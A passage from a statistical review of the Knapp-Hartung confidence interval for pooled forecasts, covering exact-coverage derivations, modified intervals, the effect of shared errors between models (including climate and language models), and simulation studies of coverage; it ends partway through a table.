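Σzᵢ² = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − θ̂)² + (Σwᵢ)(θ̂ − θ)²

The left side is the squared length of a vector of k independent standard normal variables. The last term is the square of that vector's component in one fixed direction. The remaining term, (k − 1)q, is the vector's squared length in the other k − 1 directions, so it has a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and is independent of θ̂. Dividing the standard normal variable √(Σwᵢ)(θ̂ − θ) by √q therefore gives a variable that has a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

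Hartung proved this result with matrices in *An Alternative Method for Meta-Analysis*. He did not use the simple form for his own test because, in his numerical work, it was much more sensitive to errors in the estimated weights than a more complicated alternative. Hartung and Guido Knapp returned to the simple form in 2001, and Sidik and Jonkman independently proposed the same interval in 2002. In *Improved tests for a random effects meta-regression with a single covariate* (2003), Knapp and Hartung extended the method to meta-regression, which relates study results to study characteristics.

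If the weights are the true ones, the Wald interval is also exact, and it is narrower on average, so the proof gives no reason to prefer the Knapp-Hartung interval. Van Aert and Jackson give one by treating the pooled mean as a weighted regression with no predictors. In that regression, the Wald interval assumes that every total variance σᵢ² + τ² is known, while the Knapp-Hartung interval assumes only that these variances are known up to a common multiple, which is estimated from the data. Regression software usually makes this weaker assumption by default, so a regression with no predictors and weights 1/(σᵢ² + τ̂²) gives the Knapp-Hartung standard error directly.

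The algebra shows the same thing. With inverse-variance weights, the adjusted variance is

q Var(θ̂) = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − θ̂)² / [(k − 1)Σwᵢ]

If every total variance is too large by a factor of three, every weight is too small by the same factor, and the factor cancels in the Knapp-Hartung variance. The Wald variance would be three times too large. Van Aert and Jackson describe the correction as direct and crude. They consider its assumption, that the total variances are known up to a common factor, implausible for a few small studies, but less implausible than assuming the variances are known completely.

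### Exact coverage for equally precise models

Suppose all the models have the same within-model variance σ². The pooled estimate is then the plain mean ȳ and, with S² again the sample variance of the forecasts,

q = S²/(σ² + τ̂²)

Var(θ̂) = (σ² + τ̂²)/k

q Var(θ̂) = S²/k

The estimate of τ² has cancelled, and the interval is

ȳ ± t S/√k

This is the ordinary t interval for the mean of a sample. Under the random-effects model, equally precise forecasts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ² + τ², so the t interval has exact coverage, even with only two forecasts. Van Aert and Jackson credit this result to Sidik and Jonkman and call the equal-variance setting artificial. That is true for trials of different sizes and for most sets of forecasts, but this is the only case in which the adjustment's behaviour can be worked out completely.

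When all forecasts have the same stated standard error, the choice of estimator for the between-model variance does not affect the Knapp-Hartung interval. In Pool A (forecasts 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, each with standard error 0.1), replacing the REML estimate with the smaller maximum likelihood estimate reduces the half-width of the Wald interval from 0.18 to 0.155, but the Knapp-Hartung half-width stays at 0.29. The Knapp-Hartung interval also does not depend on the stated variance σ², so it would be the same if every team overstated its uncertainty tenfold. Its coverage is exact only if the true variances are equal and the forecasts are independent and normally distributed.

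Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017) note in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis* that the adjustment simplifies further when the models are equally precise. If the REML estimate τ̂² is positive, σ² + τ̂² equals S², so q is exactly 1 and the adjustment changes only the quantile. If the estimate is zero, q is S²/σ², which is at most 1. All the widening therefore comes from the t quantile, and q can only narrow the interval.

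When τ² is much larger than σ², the REML estimate is almost always positive and the Wald standard error is S/√k. By the same reasoning, the coverage of the Wald interval is then the probability that a t variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

| Models (k) | t multiplier for a 95% interval | Coverage of the 95% Wald interval when τ² dominates | Value of q below which the Knapp-Hartung interval is narrower than the Wald interval |
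|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 70% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 86% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 88% | 0.50 |
| 11 | 2.23 | 92% | 0.77 |

A 95% Wald interval misses θ almost four times as often as it should with three models that disagree strongly, and about one and a half times as often as it should with eleven.

With only two models, the Knapp-Hartung interval has to be very wide to achieve correct coverage. Two equally precise forecasts of 0.8 and 1.0 for a reproduction number give a 95% interval from −0.37 to 2.17, although a reproduction number cannot be negative. Huang and colleagues consider such intervals often effectively useless. For equally precise models, the average half-width falls from 7.2 times the standard deviation of a single forecast with two models to 2.2 times with three and 1.5 times with four.

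### Models of unequal precision

When the σᵢ² differ, τ̂² no longer cancels, so it affects the weights and therefore both θ̂ and q. Because τ̂² is estimated from the same forecasts, θ̂ is no longer exactly normal, (k − 1)q no longer has exactly a chi-square distribution, and θ̂ and q are no longer independent. Jackson and colleagues list the poorly understood behaviour of q among their concerns about the method.

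How much this matters depends on the kind of error in the weights. The adjustment corrects an error that multiplies every total variance by the same factor, but an error in τ̂² adds the same amount to each one. The two errors are equivalent if the σᵢ² are equal, and nearly so if both τ² and its estimate are much larger than all the σᵢ². They differ greatly when one model's interval is narrow and τ̂² is far too small.

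Suppose one model has a standard error of 0.02, three have standard errors of 0.1, and τ² is 0.01. The best weights give the first model 39% of the total, but an analyst who took τ² to be zero would give it 89%. With the analyst's weights, the pooled estimate would have a true standard deviation of 0.091 but a Wald standard error of only 0.019. The Knapp-Hartung adjustment would raise the standard error to about 0.032 (the square root of its average variance), about a third of the true value. The adjustment falls short because the first model's large weight keeps the pooled estimate close to its forecast, and the other three models have too little weight for their disagreement to raise q enough.

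The exactness proof therefore does not cover the pools where inverse-variance weighting matters most. In the simulations in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015), coverage was good with equal standard errors but fell below the nominal level when a few studies differed widely in precision.

### Why the interval can become narrower

Pool B (0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03, again with standard errors of 0.1) shows what can happen when the forecasts agree closely. These are the half-widths of the 95% intervals for both pools, including the modified interval, which does not let q fall below 1:

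| | τ̂² | q | Wald | Knapp-Hartung | Modified Knapp-Hartung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 0.0233 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Pool B | 0 | 0.067 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.159 |

In Pool A, q is 1 and the t quantile widens the interval by 62%, to between 0.71 and 1.29. In Pool B, the forecasts vary much less than their stated standard errors imply. The estimate of τ² cannot go below zero to account for this, so q falls to 0.067. Multiplying the width by the square root of q, 0.26, more than offsets the larger quantile, and the interval shrinks to between 0.96 and 1.04.

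The Knapp-Hartung interval can be narrower than the Wald interval, even though the adjustment is meant to allow for uncertainty that the Wald interval ignores. With four equally precise models, this happens in about 23% of pools when τ² = 0 and about 10% when τ² = σ². It also happens in published meta-analyses, mostly when τ̂² is zero. In the extreme case of two identical forecasts, which rounding could easily produce, q is zero, so the interval has zero width.

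Coverage can still be right because it is an average over all the pools that might have arisen. For equally precise models, the error in ȳ is independent of S. If S equals the true standard deviation of a forecast, the interval for four models contains θ 99.9% of the time. This falls to 89% if S is half the true value and 57% if it is a quarter. The t quantile makes these percentages average exactly 95% over the distribution of S.

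An analyst with Pool B in hand may not find that average much comfort. If the stated standard errors are correct and τ² = 0, an interval as narrow as Pool B's contains θ only about 59% of the time. If τ² is positive, it does so less often. The estimate of τ² is visible to the analyst, so it is reasonable to ask for the coverage among pools in which it is zero. For four equally precise models with correct standard errors, the results above give:

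| 95% interval | All pools, τ² = 0 | All pools, τ² = σ² | Only pools with τ̂² = 0, τ² = 0 | Only pools with τ̂² = 0, τ² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 96% | 91% | 95% | 83% |
| Knapp-Hartung | 95% | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| Modified Knapp-Hartung | 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% | 98% |

Nearly all the misses of the Knapp-Hartung interval occur when τ̂² is zero. In those pools it still does about as well as the Wald interval, slightly worse if τ² is zero and slightly better if τ² = σ². Jackson and colleagues dismiss the zero estimate as an objection to the method, because in published data with τ̂² = 0 the adjusted interval is about as likely to be wider than the Wald interval as narrower. The comparison with the Wald interval is fair, but neither interval is reliable after a zero estimate if the models do differ.

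### The modified interval

The modified Knapp-Hartung interval replaces q with

q* = max(1, q)

Röver and colleagues trace this rule to Knapp and Hartung's work on meta-regression. The rule makes the interval at least as wide as a Wald interval with a t quantile in place of the normal one. With equally precise models and REML, q never exceeds 1, so the modified interval equals this Wald-type interval. Its coverage is then at least 95%, because its standard error is never smaller than S/√k. The table shows that coverage is far above 95% when τ² is small, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

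The choice between the Knapp-Hartung interval and its modified version can change a conclusion. Röver and colleagues discuss three studies of a genetic variant and juvenile arthritis in which τ̂² was zero and q was 0.31. Even with this small q, the Knapp-Hartung interval for three studies is about a fifth wider than the Wald interval, and both exclude the value for no association. The modified interval is more than twice as wide as the Wald interval and includes that value. The data are not enough to tell which interval is right, because the Q-profile interval for τ² extends from zero to values that imply very large differences between the studies.

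Van Aert and Jackson prefer a lower limit, √q ≥ z/t, which is the same as reporting the wider of the Wald and Knapp-Hartung intervals. In Pool B it gives a half-width of 0.098, compared with 0.159 for the modified interval. They justify having some limit by arguing that meta-analysts, unlike most users of regression, already have reasonable estimates of the total variances, so q ought to be close to 1. Taken literally, this argument also counts against very large values of q, and they concede that they cannot say how close to 1 it should be.

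Their defence is weaker for forecasts because it relies on the σᵢ². If all four teams in Pool B have overstated their uncertainty, a q of 0.067 is a sensible correction, and a lower limit of 1 puts the overstatement back into the interval. If the close agreement is luck, the limit prevents a badly overconfident result. Shared error would make the narrow interval even more overconfident. An analyst cannot distinguish these cases from the forecasts alone. Without independent evidence that the teams overstate their uncertainty, the analyst has good reason to use the modified interval, since an interval that is too wide is usually less harmful than one that is too narrow.

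### The interval under equal weights

The derivations so far use inverse-variance weights for the mean. Knapp (2023), in *Common Mean Problem and RE Meta-Analysis Model*, questions those weights even for trials, asking whether a result should get the most weight because it came from a homogeneous group of patients. The teams that pooled reproduction numbers used equal weights instead. Applying the Knapp-Hartung adjustment to an equally weighted mean requires a decision about q.

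Maishman and colleagues give a formula that mixes the two sets of weights. The pooled estimate is the plain mean ȳ, and its variance before adjustment is Σ(σᵢ² + τ̂²)/k². The scaling factor keeps the inverse-variance weights but measures deviations from ȳ:

q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (k − 1)

The inverse-variance mean minimises this weighted sum of squares, so measuring deviations from any other centre makes it larger. To find out by how much on average, write vᵢ = σᵢ² + τ² for the true total variances and suppose that wᵢ = 1/vᵢ. For independent forecasts,

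E(yᵢ − ȳ)² = vᵢ − 2vᵢ/k + Σvᵢ/k²

Multiplying by wᵢ and adding over the models gives k − 2 + ΣwᵢΣvᵢ/k², so

E(q) = (k − 2 + ΣwᵢΣvᵢ/k²) / (k − 1)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, ΣwᵢΣvᵢ is at least k², with equality only if all the vᵢ are equal. The expected value of q is therefore at least 1, and the adjusted variance is too large on average whenever the models differ in precision. This calculation treats τ² as known, but even then the formula no longer gives an exact t distribution.

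The excess is small if disagreement between the models dominates. For one model with a standard error of 0.02 and three with 0.1, E(q) is 1.03 when τ² = 0.01. When τ² = 0, E(q) is 2.44, which makes the standard error about 56% too large. The formula also restores some of the influence that equal weights were meant to remove, because a team that claims a small standard error gives its own deviation from ȳ a large weight in q.

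A simpler choice is to use S²/k as the variance of the plain mean. Averaging Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² over independent forecasts with a common mean θ gives

E(S²) = Σvᵢ/k

E(S²/k) = Σvᵢ/k² = Var(ȳ)

S²/k is thus an unbiased estimate of the variance of ȳ even when the models differ in precision. It can be computed without τ² or the stated σᵢ², and it gives the ordinary t interval, ȳ ± t S/√k.

Coverage is exact if the variances vᵢ are equal and approximate otherwise. Unequal variances do not always make the interval too narrow. If one model's error e is much larger than all the others, the error in the mean and S/√k are both about |e|/k. The t multiplier is larger than 1, so the interval contains θ.

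The two versions can differ considerably when the forecasts agree. Suppose the standard error of the 0.97 forecast in Pool B is 0.02 instead of 0.1. The REML estimate of τ² is still zero. With equal weights, the formula that uses inverse-variance weights in q gives a half-width of 0.123, while the t interval still has a half-width of 0.041. If the standard error of the 0.8 forecast in Pool A changes in the same way, the half-widths are 0.30 and 0.29.

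S²/k is the more consistent choice for an analyst who chose equal weights because they distrust the stated uncertainties. In Pool B it has the same weakness as the unmodified Knapp-Hartung interval, since four forecasts that agree by chance give a very narrow interval. A cautious analyst can guard against this by using the larger of S²/k and Σ(σᵢ² + τ̂²)/k² with the t quantile, so that the stated uncertainties can only widen the interval.

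## Theory: what shared errors do to the interval

The Knapp-Hartung interval has exact coverage for equally precise models only if their forecasts are independent. Both τ̂² and q depend on the differences between forecasts, which don't change when every model makes the same error.

### An error that cancels out of the differences

Let φ be the true value of the quantity and split each model's error into two parts:

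yᵢ = φ + c + uᵢ

All k models share the error c, while uᵢ is specific to model i. Suppose c and the uᵢ are independent and normal with mean zero. If each forecast's total error has variance v, and c contributes a share ρ of that variance, then ρ is also the correlation between any two models' total errors.

The population mean θ includes any bias that every model shares. People who use a forecast usually want φ, so coverage in this section means coverage of φ.

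Averaging shrinks the uᵢ but not c, and the sample variance S² depends only on the uᵢ. Therefore

Var(ȳ) = ρv + (1 − ρ)v/k = v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

E(S²) = (1 − ρ)v

With independent errors, these would be v/k and v. A shared error makes the mean less certain and makes the forecasts look more alike.

Shared errors lower the estimate of τ². If every model has the same within-model variance σ², the REML estimate before truncation at zero is S² − σ², where S² is the sample variance of the forecasts. This estimate averages τ² − ρv, where v = σ² + τ² and ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. With τ² = σ² and ρ = 0.3, the average is only 40% of τ².

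### Why more models make coverage worse

Because c cancels out of S, the error in ȳ is still independent of S, and (k − 1)S²/[(1 − ρ)v] has a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The ratio (ȳ − φ)/(S/√k) is therefore a t variable multiplied by √{[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/(1 − ρ)}. If t* is the usual multiplier, the interval ȳ ± t* S/√k has coverage

P(|t| < t* √[(1 − ρ)/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)])

where t has k − 1 degrees of freedom. For a nominal 95% interval this gives:

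| Models (k) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| 5 | 91% | 81% | 61% |
| 12 | 82% | 61% | 38% |
| 30 | 67% | 41% | 23% |

Going from five models to twelve at ρ = 0.3 makes the interval 47% narrower on average but reduces the standard deviation of the mean's error by only 10%. As k grows, the width shrinks towards zero, while the error's standard deviation never falls below √(ρv). Coverage falls least for very small pools because their t multiplier is large.

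The modified Knapp-Hartung interval improves coverage if the teams' stated variances account for their whole error, including the shared part. It never uses a variance below σ²/k, so with σ² = v and ρ = 0.3 its coverage is at least 94% for five models and 71% for twelve, compared with 81% and 61% for the unmodified interval. Coverage still falls as the pool grows.

In practice, correlations differ between pairs of models. The formulas for Var(ȳ) and E(S²) still hold if the variances are equal and ρ is the average correlation over all pairs, but the coverage formula is then only approximate.

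### The effective number of models

A convenient summary is the number of independent models whose mean would have the same variance:

k_eff = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.3, the effective number of models, k_eff, is 2.3 for five models, 2.8 for twelve and 3.1 for thirty. It stays below 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here, however many models are pooled.

Climate scientists have calculated effective numbers for climate models, though not always with this formula. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of 35 climate quantities. For their main analysis, they mapped each model's errors, removed the part of each map that matched the average error of all the models, and correlated what remained. They found about 7.5 to 9 effective models. When they left the common pattern in, one of their two methods gave only three to four. The lower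 figure is more relevant to an interval meant to contain the truth, because averaging the models cannot remove the common pattern.

Even an effective number of three to four is probably too high for a pooled mean. The method behind it calculates the effective number as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If all pairs have correlation ρ, this equals k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ²]. The formula for k_eff has ρ in place of ρ², so it gives a smaller number when ρ is between 0 and 1. Pennell and Reichler found average correlations between pairs of models of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. For 24 models, those correlations give k_eff values from 4.3 down to 1.6. These figures are only a rough guide because the correlations are across locations, while the coverage formula needs correlations across repeated forecasts.

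### Shared code and data

The reasons for the similarity are well documented. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, review the evidence that climate research groups share literature, evaluation data, simplified formulas for small-scale processes, and sections of code. They cite Boé's finding that two models gave measurably closer results if they shared even one component, such as the ocean model. Sharing is also concentrated in a few model families. A research summary from the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) describes a family tree of 167 models, in which the three largest families supply about 70% of the models in CMIP6, the sixth phase of the main international archive of climate simulations.

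Duplicates can move the pooled estimate as well as narrow its interval. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) bases its main analysis on 13 models chosen to account for dependence between models. Under a medium emissions scenario, the estimated probability of warming by more than 2 °C was 0.72 with these 13 models and 0.85 with all 24 available models, including duplicates.

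However, models can produce similar results without sharing an error. Abramowitz and colleagues note that good models should agree wherever observations have shown how a process works. This is a reason to correlate the models' errors instead of their forecasts, although calculating errors requires an observed outcome.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, correlated the errors of models that forecast weekly COVID-19 cases for a shared American archive, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The average correlation was about 0.60. Within groups, it was 0.82 when they sorted the models into three groups and 0.91 when they used four. They attribute the shared errors to a small set of methods fitted to the same surveillance data. At a correlation of 0.60, any number of models is worth at most 1.7 independent ones. The average is imprecise, since different pairs of models overlapped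 in different periods, and some of the correlations between groups were negative.

Measured error correlations also reflect chance variation in the outcome. If cases jump unexpectedly one week, every forecast is too low, including a perfect forecast of the expected number. Abramowitz and colleagues report an argument that even independent climate models should have an error correlation of 0.5, because if the models and the observations all vary equally and independently around the same mean, half the variance of each model's error comes from the observations. An interval for the outcome has to allow for this shared variation, unlike an interval for the expected value. The 0.60 for COVID-19 cases therefore overstates the ρ that matters for an expected value, by an unknown amount.

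### Language models as forecasters

It is easy to collect dozens of forecasts from large language models, but measurements so far suggest that their errors are very highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Chance in the outcomes accounts for part of this correlation, but probably not all of it. The mean squared error was 0.084 for the site's human forecasters and 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. Even if the humans' error were entirely due to chance, removing that chance from the models' errors would leave a correlation of about 0.5.

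Those models are now old, and there is less evidence on newer ones. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, on 113 Metaculus questions. They measured how similar the forecasts were, not how similar the errors were, and found that most of the leading models gave closely matching probabilities. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the rest, and removing it hurt the best five-forecast combination most.

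The most detailed measurements of shared error come from estimation rather than forecasting. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in powers of ten, which suits pooling by averages. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. The models also tended to be wrong in the same direction, with all of them overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones.

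Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors of two answers from the same model. The correlation was close to zero once they subtracted the model's average error on the question, so repeated runs behave like independent draws around the model's typical answer. The spread of those runs measures only sampling noise, and a Knapp-Hartung interval built from them estimates the model's typical answer. If the errors were normal, a 95% interval from 30 runs of one model would contain the right answer about 9% of the time, and one from 30 different models about 24% of the time.

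Averaging repeated runs can still improve a forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, found that averaging five runs was much more accurate than using one, and that averaging fifteen gave a modest further gain. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7% for the median model, because there was little sampling noise to remove. Whether the gain is large or small, an analyst pooling several models should average each model's runs first and enter the result as one forecast. The variance of that average can go into σᵢ², but it covers only the sampling noise.

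Discussion can make the interval too narrow. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let groups of models see each other's answers and revise them over three rounds, the spread within groups fell by 93%, but the error common to a model's answers hardly changed. An interval based on that spread would shrink to less than a tenth of its width with almost no gain in accuracy. Human teams that compare results before submitting them could have the same problem, so pooling the forecasts they made beforehand is safer.

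### Grouping related models

If the analyst knows which models share data or code, a multilevel model can include an error for each group. For model i in group j,

yᵢⱼ = θ + gⱼ + uᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where gⱼ is common to the group and has variance ω², uᵢⱼ is the model's own departure, with variance τ², and εᵢⱼ is its within-model error. REML can estimate ω² and τ² together. The analyst has to define the groups beforehand, and there must be enough of them, because the estimate of ω² from three groups is as unreliable as an estimate of τ² from three models.

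Cluster-robust standard errors use the same groups without modelling the correlation inside them. They add up the weighted residuals in each group before squaring, so errors that point the same way reinforce each other. With m groups, a common version is

Var(θ̂) ≈ [m/(m − 1)] Σⱼ[Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢⱼ − θ̂)]² / (Σwᵢ)²

where the inner sum covers the models in group j and the last sum covers all the models. With equal weights and groups of equal size, this is the sample variance of the group means divided by m. A t quantile with m − 1 degrees of freedom then gives the ordinary t interval for the group means, which is exact if those means are independent and normal with equal variances.

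If twelve equally precise models fall into three groups of four, with an error correlation of 0.8 within groups and none between them, the ordinary 95% interval from the twelve forecasts covers the true value about 64% of the time. The interval from the three group means has 95% coverage but is almost four times as wide on average. If errors in different groups also have a correlation of 0.3, coverage falls to about 47% for the ordinary interval and 88% for the grouped one. The grouped interval falls short because grouping corrects only for errors shared within groups, not for error shared by all twelve models.

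The right groups are not always obvious. Abramowitz and colleagues generally recommend using one climate model from each institution, but also recommend dropping near-copies from different institutions and keeping clearly different models from the same institution. For language models, the evidence on grouping by developer is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a difference between models of the same family and others.

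### Assuming a correlation

An analyst who has an estimate of ρ can correct the interval directly. Replacing k with k_eff in S²/k is not enough, because S² is itself too small by a factor of 1 − ρ. The full correction is

ȳ ± t* (S/√k) √{[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/(1 − ρ)}

which has exact coverage if ρ is right and the errors are normal, equally variable and equally correlated. The estimate of ρ has to come from past forecasts of similar quantities whose outcomes are known. Dudley and Eisenberg warn that correlations can change over time and between targets, so an old estimate may not fit a new wave of an epidemic.

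Without such a record, the analyst can try several values of ρ and report how the interval changes. The team that pooled British estimates of the reproduction number also examined correlated models. For the two example pools, each with four forecasts averaging 1.0, the half-widths of the 95% interval are:

| Assumed ρ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A (0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2) | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.77 |
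| Pool B (0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The same ρ is not equally plausible for both pools. If the stated standard errors of 0.1 correctly describe each model's total error, v is 0.01, while S² in Pool B is only 0.00067. Setting S² equal to its expected value, (1 − ρ)v, gives ρ = 0.93. The four models would then be equivalent to 1.05 independent ones, and the standard error of their mean would be 0.097, barely below the 0.1 for a single model. But luck or overstated standard errors would explain the small spread just as well, so the calculation shows that ρ may be high but does not estimate it reliably.

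### Why the forecasts cannot reveal an error common to all

Suppose the forecasts in a pool average 1.0. The true value could be 1.0 with no shared error, or 0.8 with a shared error of 0.2. The forecasts fit both explanations equally well, because every residual, group difference and variance estimate is the same in both cases. Adding models from the same population, using a better estimator of τ² or dividing the models into finer groups does not help to distinguish the two explanations.

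Testing models against each other has the same limitation. Climate researchers sometimes treat one model's output as the truth and check how well a weighted combination of the others predicts it. Abramowitz and colleagues regard success in this test as necessary but not sufficient, because shared biases make the models agree with each other more than with observations.

The analyst can at least include the common error in the uncertainty. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) selects climate models that it treats as exchangeable, then adds an unknown discrepancy between the climate system and a representative model. The equivalent for a pooled forecast is to add a variance for c to Var(θ̂) without dividing it by k. That variance has to come from outside the pool, from past errors or expert judgement. Past errors are available for forecasts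 of weekly deaths or hospital admissions, because these are eventually counted. The true reproduction number is never observed, so the size of the common error in its estimates remains largely a matter of judgement.

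## Simulation studies of REML and interval coverage

The Knapp-Hartung interval has exact coverage for equally precise, independent forecasts, but no simple formula gives its coverage when precision differs. Statisticians find it by simulation instead. They choose a true mean θ, a between-study variance τ², a number of studies k and a size for each study. They then repeat these steps thousands of times:

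1. Draw k underlying values from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance τ².
2. Add a random error to each value, larger on average for smaller studies.
3. Estimate τ² and calculate the intervals as an analyst would, without using the true θ or τ².
4. Record the estimate of τ² and whether each interval contains θ.

The estimator's bias is its average estimate of τ² minus the true value. With 10,000 repetitions, an interval with a true coverage of 95% will usually have an observed coverage between 94.6% and 95.4%, so a shortfall of one percentage point is unlikely to be chance.

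### The designs

Langan et al. and Bakbergenuly et al. studied both the estimates of τ² and the intervals for the mean. Three other teams focused on the intervals. *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) compared the Knapp-Hartung interval with the usual Wald interval, using the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ² for both. *Random effects meta-analysis* (Partlett and Riley, 2016) used REML throughout. Röver et al. reused IntHout's design to test the modified interval.

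Three more recent papers propose new intervals and compare them with Knapp-Hartung: *Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part I* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025), *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020), and *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026).

| Simulation | k | Heterogeneity | Differences in precision | Repetitions |
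|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langan and colleagues | 2 to 100 | I² from 0 to 95% | None, or sizes up to 10 or 100 times apart | 5,000 |
| Bakbergenuly and colleagues | 5, 10, 30 | τ² from 0 to 1 | None, or sizes up to 7 times apart | 10,000 |
| IntHout and colleagues | 2 to 20 | I² from 0 to 90% | None, or sizes 10 times apart | 10,000 |
| Partlett and Riley | 3 to 100 | τ² from 0.1 to 10 times σ² | None, one study 10 times larger or smaller, or a mixture | 10,000 |
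| Röver and colleagues | 2 to 11 | I² from 0 to 90% | None, or sizes 10 times apart | 10,000 |
| Kronthaler and Held | 3 to 50 | I² from 0 to 90% | None, or one or two studies 10 times larger | 4,000 |
| Cunen and Hjort | 5 to 50 | τ² about 0.08 or 1.9 times σ² | Very small | 10,000 |
| Noma and Schwarzer | 4 to 20 | τ² from 0.01 to 0.20 | σᵢ² anywhere from 0.009 to 0.6 | 5,000 |

A study ten times as large as another has a tenth of the variance, so its standard error is about a third as large. Forecasting teams' stated uncertainties can easily differ by more than a factor of three, so the most unbalanced designs are the most relevant to forecasts.

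### Bias in the estimates of τ²

Langan and colleagues tested nine estimators of between-study variance on odds ratios and on standardised mean differences (the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation). In most settings REML behaved much like DerSimonian-Laird. Both were roughly unbiased with more than ten to twenty studies and too high on average with fewer. When the studies were small and heterogeneity was large, DerSimonian-Laird underestimated the variance, often by much more than REML did. Paule-Mandel also improved on DerSimonian-Laird in that setting, but its estimates were far too high when half the studies had 40 participants and half had thousands.

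The Hedges-Olkin estimator, which gives every study equal weight, had some of the largest upward bias when heterogeneity was low or moderate, especially with such a mixture of study sizes. If the variances are correct, this estimator is unbiased before truncation, so the bias comes mostly from replacing negative estimates with zero. Truncation raises an estimator's average more when the estimator is noisy. An analyst who chooses Hedges-Olkin because they distrust the stated uncertainties should therefore expect it to overstate τ² in a small pool.

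Langan and colleagues recommended REML partly because it is widely known and most statistical packages include it. A two-step method that starts from the DerSimonian-Laird estimate and then applies Paule-Mandel weights a single time had almost the same properties. Every estimator was imprecise with fewer than ten studies and often failed to detect high heterogeneity.

REML performed less well in simulations by Bakbergenuly and colleagues, which studied raw differences between two group means in trials with as few as three patients in one group. REML, DerSimonian-Laird, Paule-Mandel and a fourth standard estimator all overestimated τ² on average, especially when τ² was near zero and the trials had 40 participants or fewer. DerSimonian-Laird and REML generally had the largest bias and Paule-Mandel the smallest. In the most extreme case, with five trials of 20 patients, the estimates averaged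 1.6 to 1.8 when the true τ² was 0, and 2.4 to 2.7 when it was 1. With 100 or more participants per trial, all four estimators were acceptable.

The two teams rank REML and Paule-Mandel differently, probably for two reasons. First, the trials in the second design never differed in size by more than a factor of seven, so the design excluded the setting where Paule-Mandel does worst. Second, the σᵢ² are noisy. When a trial's variance is underestimated by chance, the trial looks very precise, and its ordinary distance from the mean counts as strong evidence of heterogeneity. DerSimonian-Laird and REML give apparently precise studies more weight than Paule-Mandel does, so this error probably affects them more.

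A forecasting team can understate its uncertainty, which has the same effect on τ̂² as underestimating a variance from a dozen patients. REML is a good choice for forecasts of very unequal precision if the stated differences in precision are real. If they mostly reflect overconfidence, the second set of simulations, in which REML showed no advantage, is the better guide.

### Coverage when studies are equally precise

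Partlett and Riley give the fullest results for intervals based on REML. Each cell shows the percentage coverage of a 95% interval for three, five and ten studies, and σ² is the within-study variance of a typical-sized study.

| Study sizes | τ² | Wald | Knapp-Hartung | Modified Knapp-Hartung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1σ² | 94, 95, 95 | 95, 94, 94 | 100, 99, 98 |
| Equal | σ² | 90, 91, 93 | 95, 95, 95 | 100, 98, 96 |
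| Equal | 10σ² | 82, 88, 92 | 95, 95, 95 | 97, 96, 96 |
| One ten times larger | 0.1σ² | 91, 92, 92 | 93, 92, 93 | 100, 98, 96 |
| One ten times larger | σ² | 79, 85, 90 | 89, 91, 93 | 97, 94, 94 |
| One ten times larger | 10σ² | 81, 87, 92 | 94, 94, 95 | 95, 95, 95 |
| Mixture of sizes | 0.1σ² | 91, 92, 93 | 94, 94, 96 | 100, 98, 97 |
| Mixture of sizes | σ² | 77, 84, 91 | 86, 90, 94 | 94, 93, 95 |
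| Mixture of sizes | 10σ² | 74, 84, 91 | 85, 91, 93 | 88, 92, 94 |

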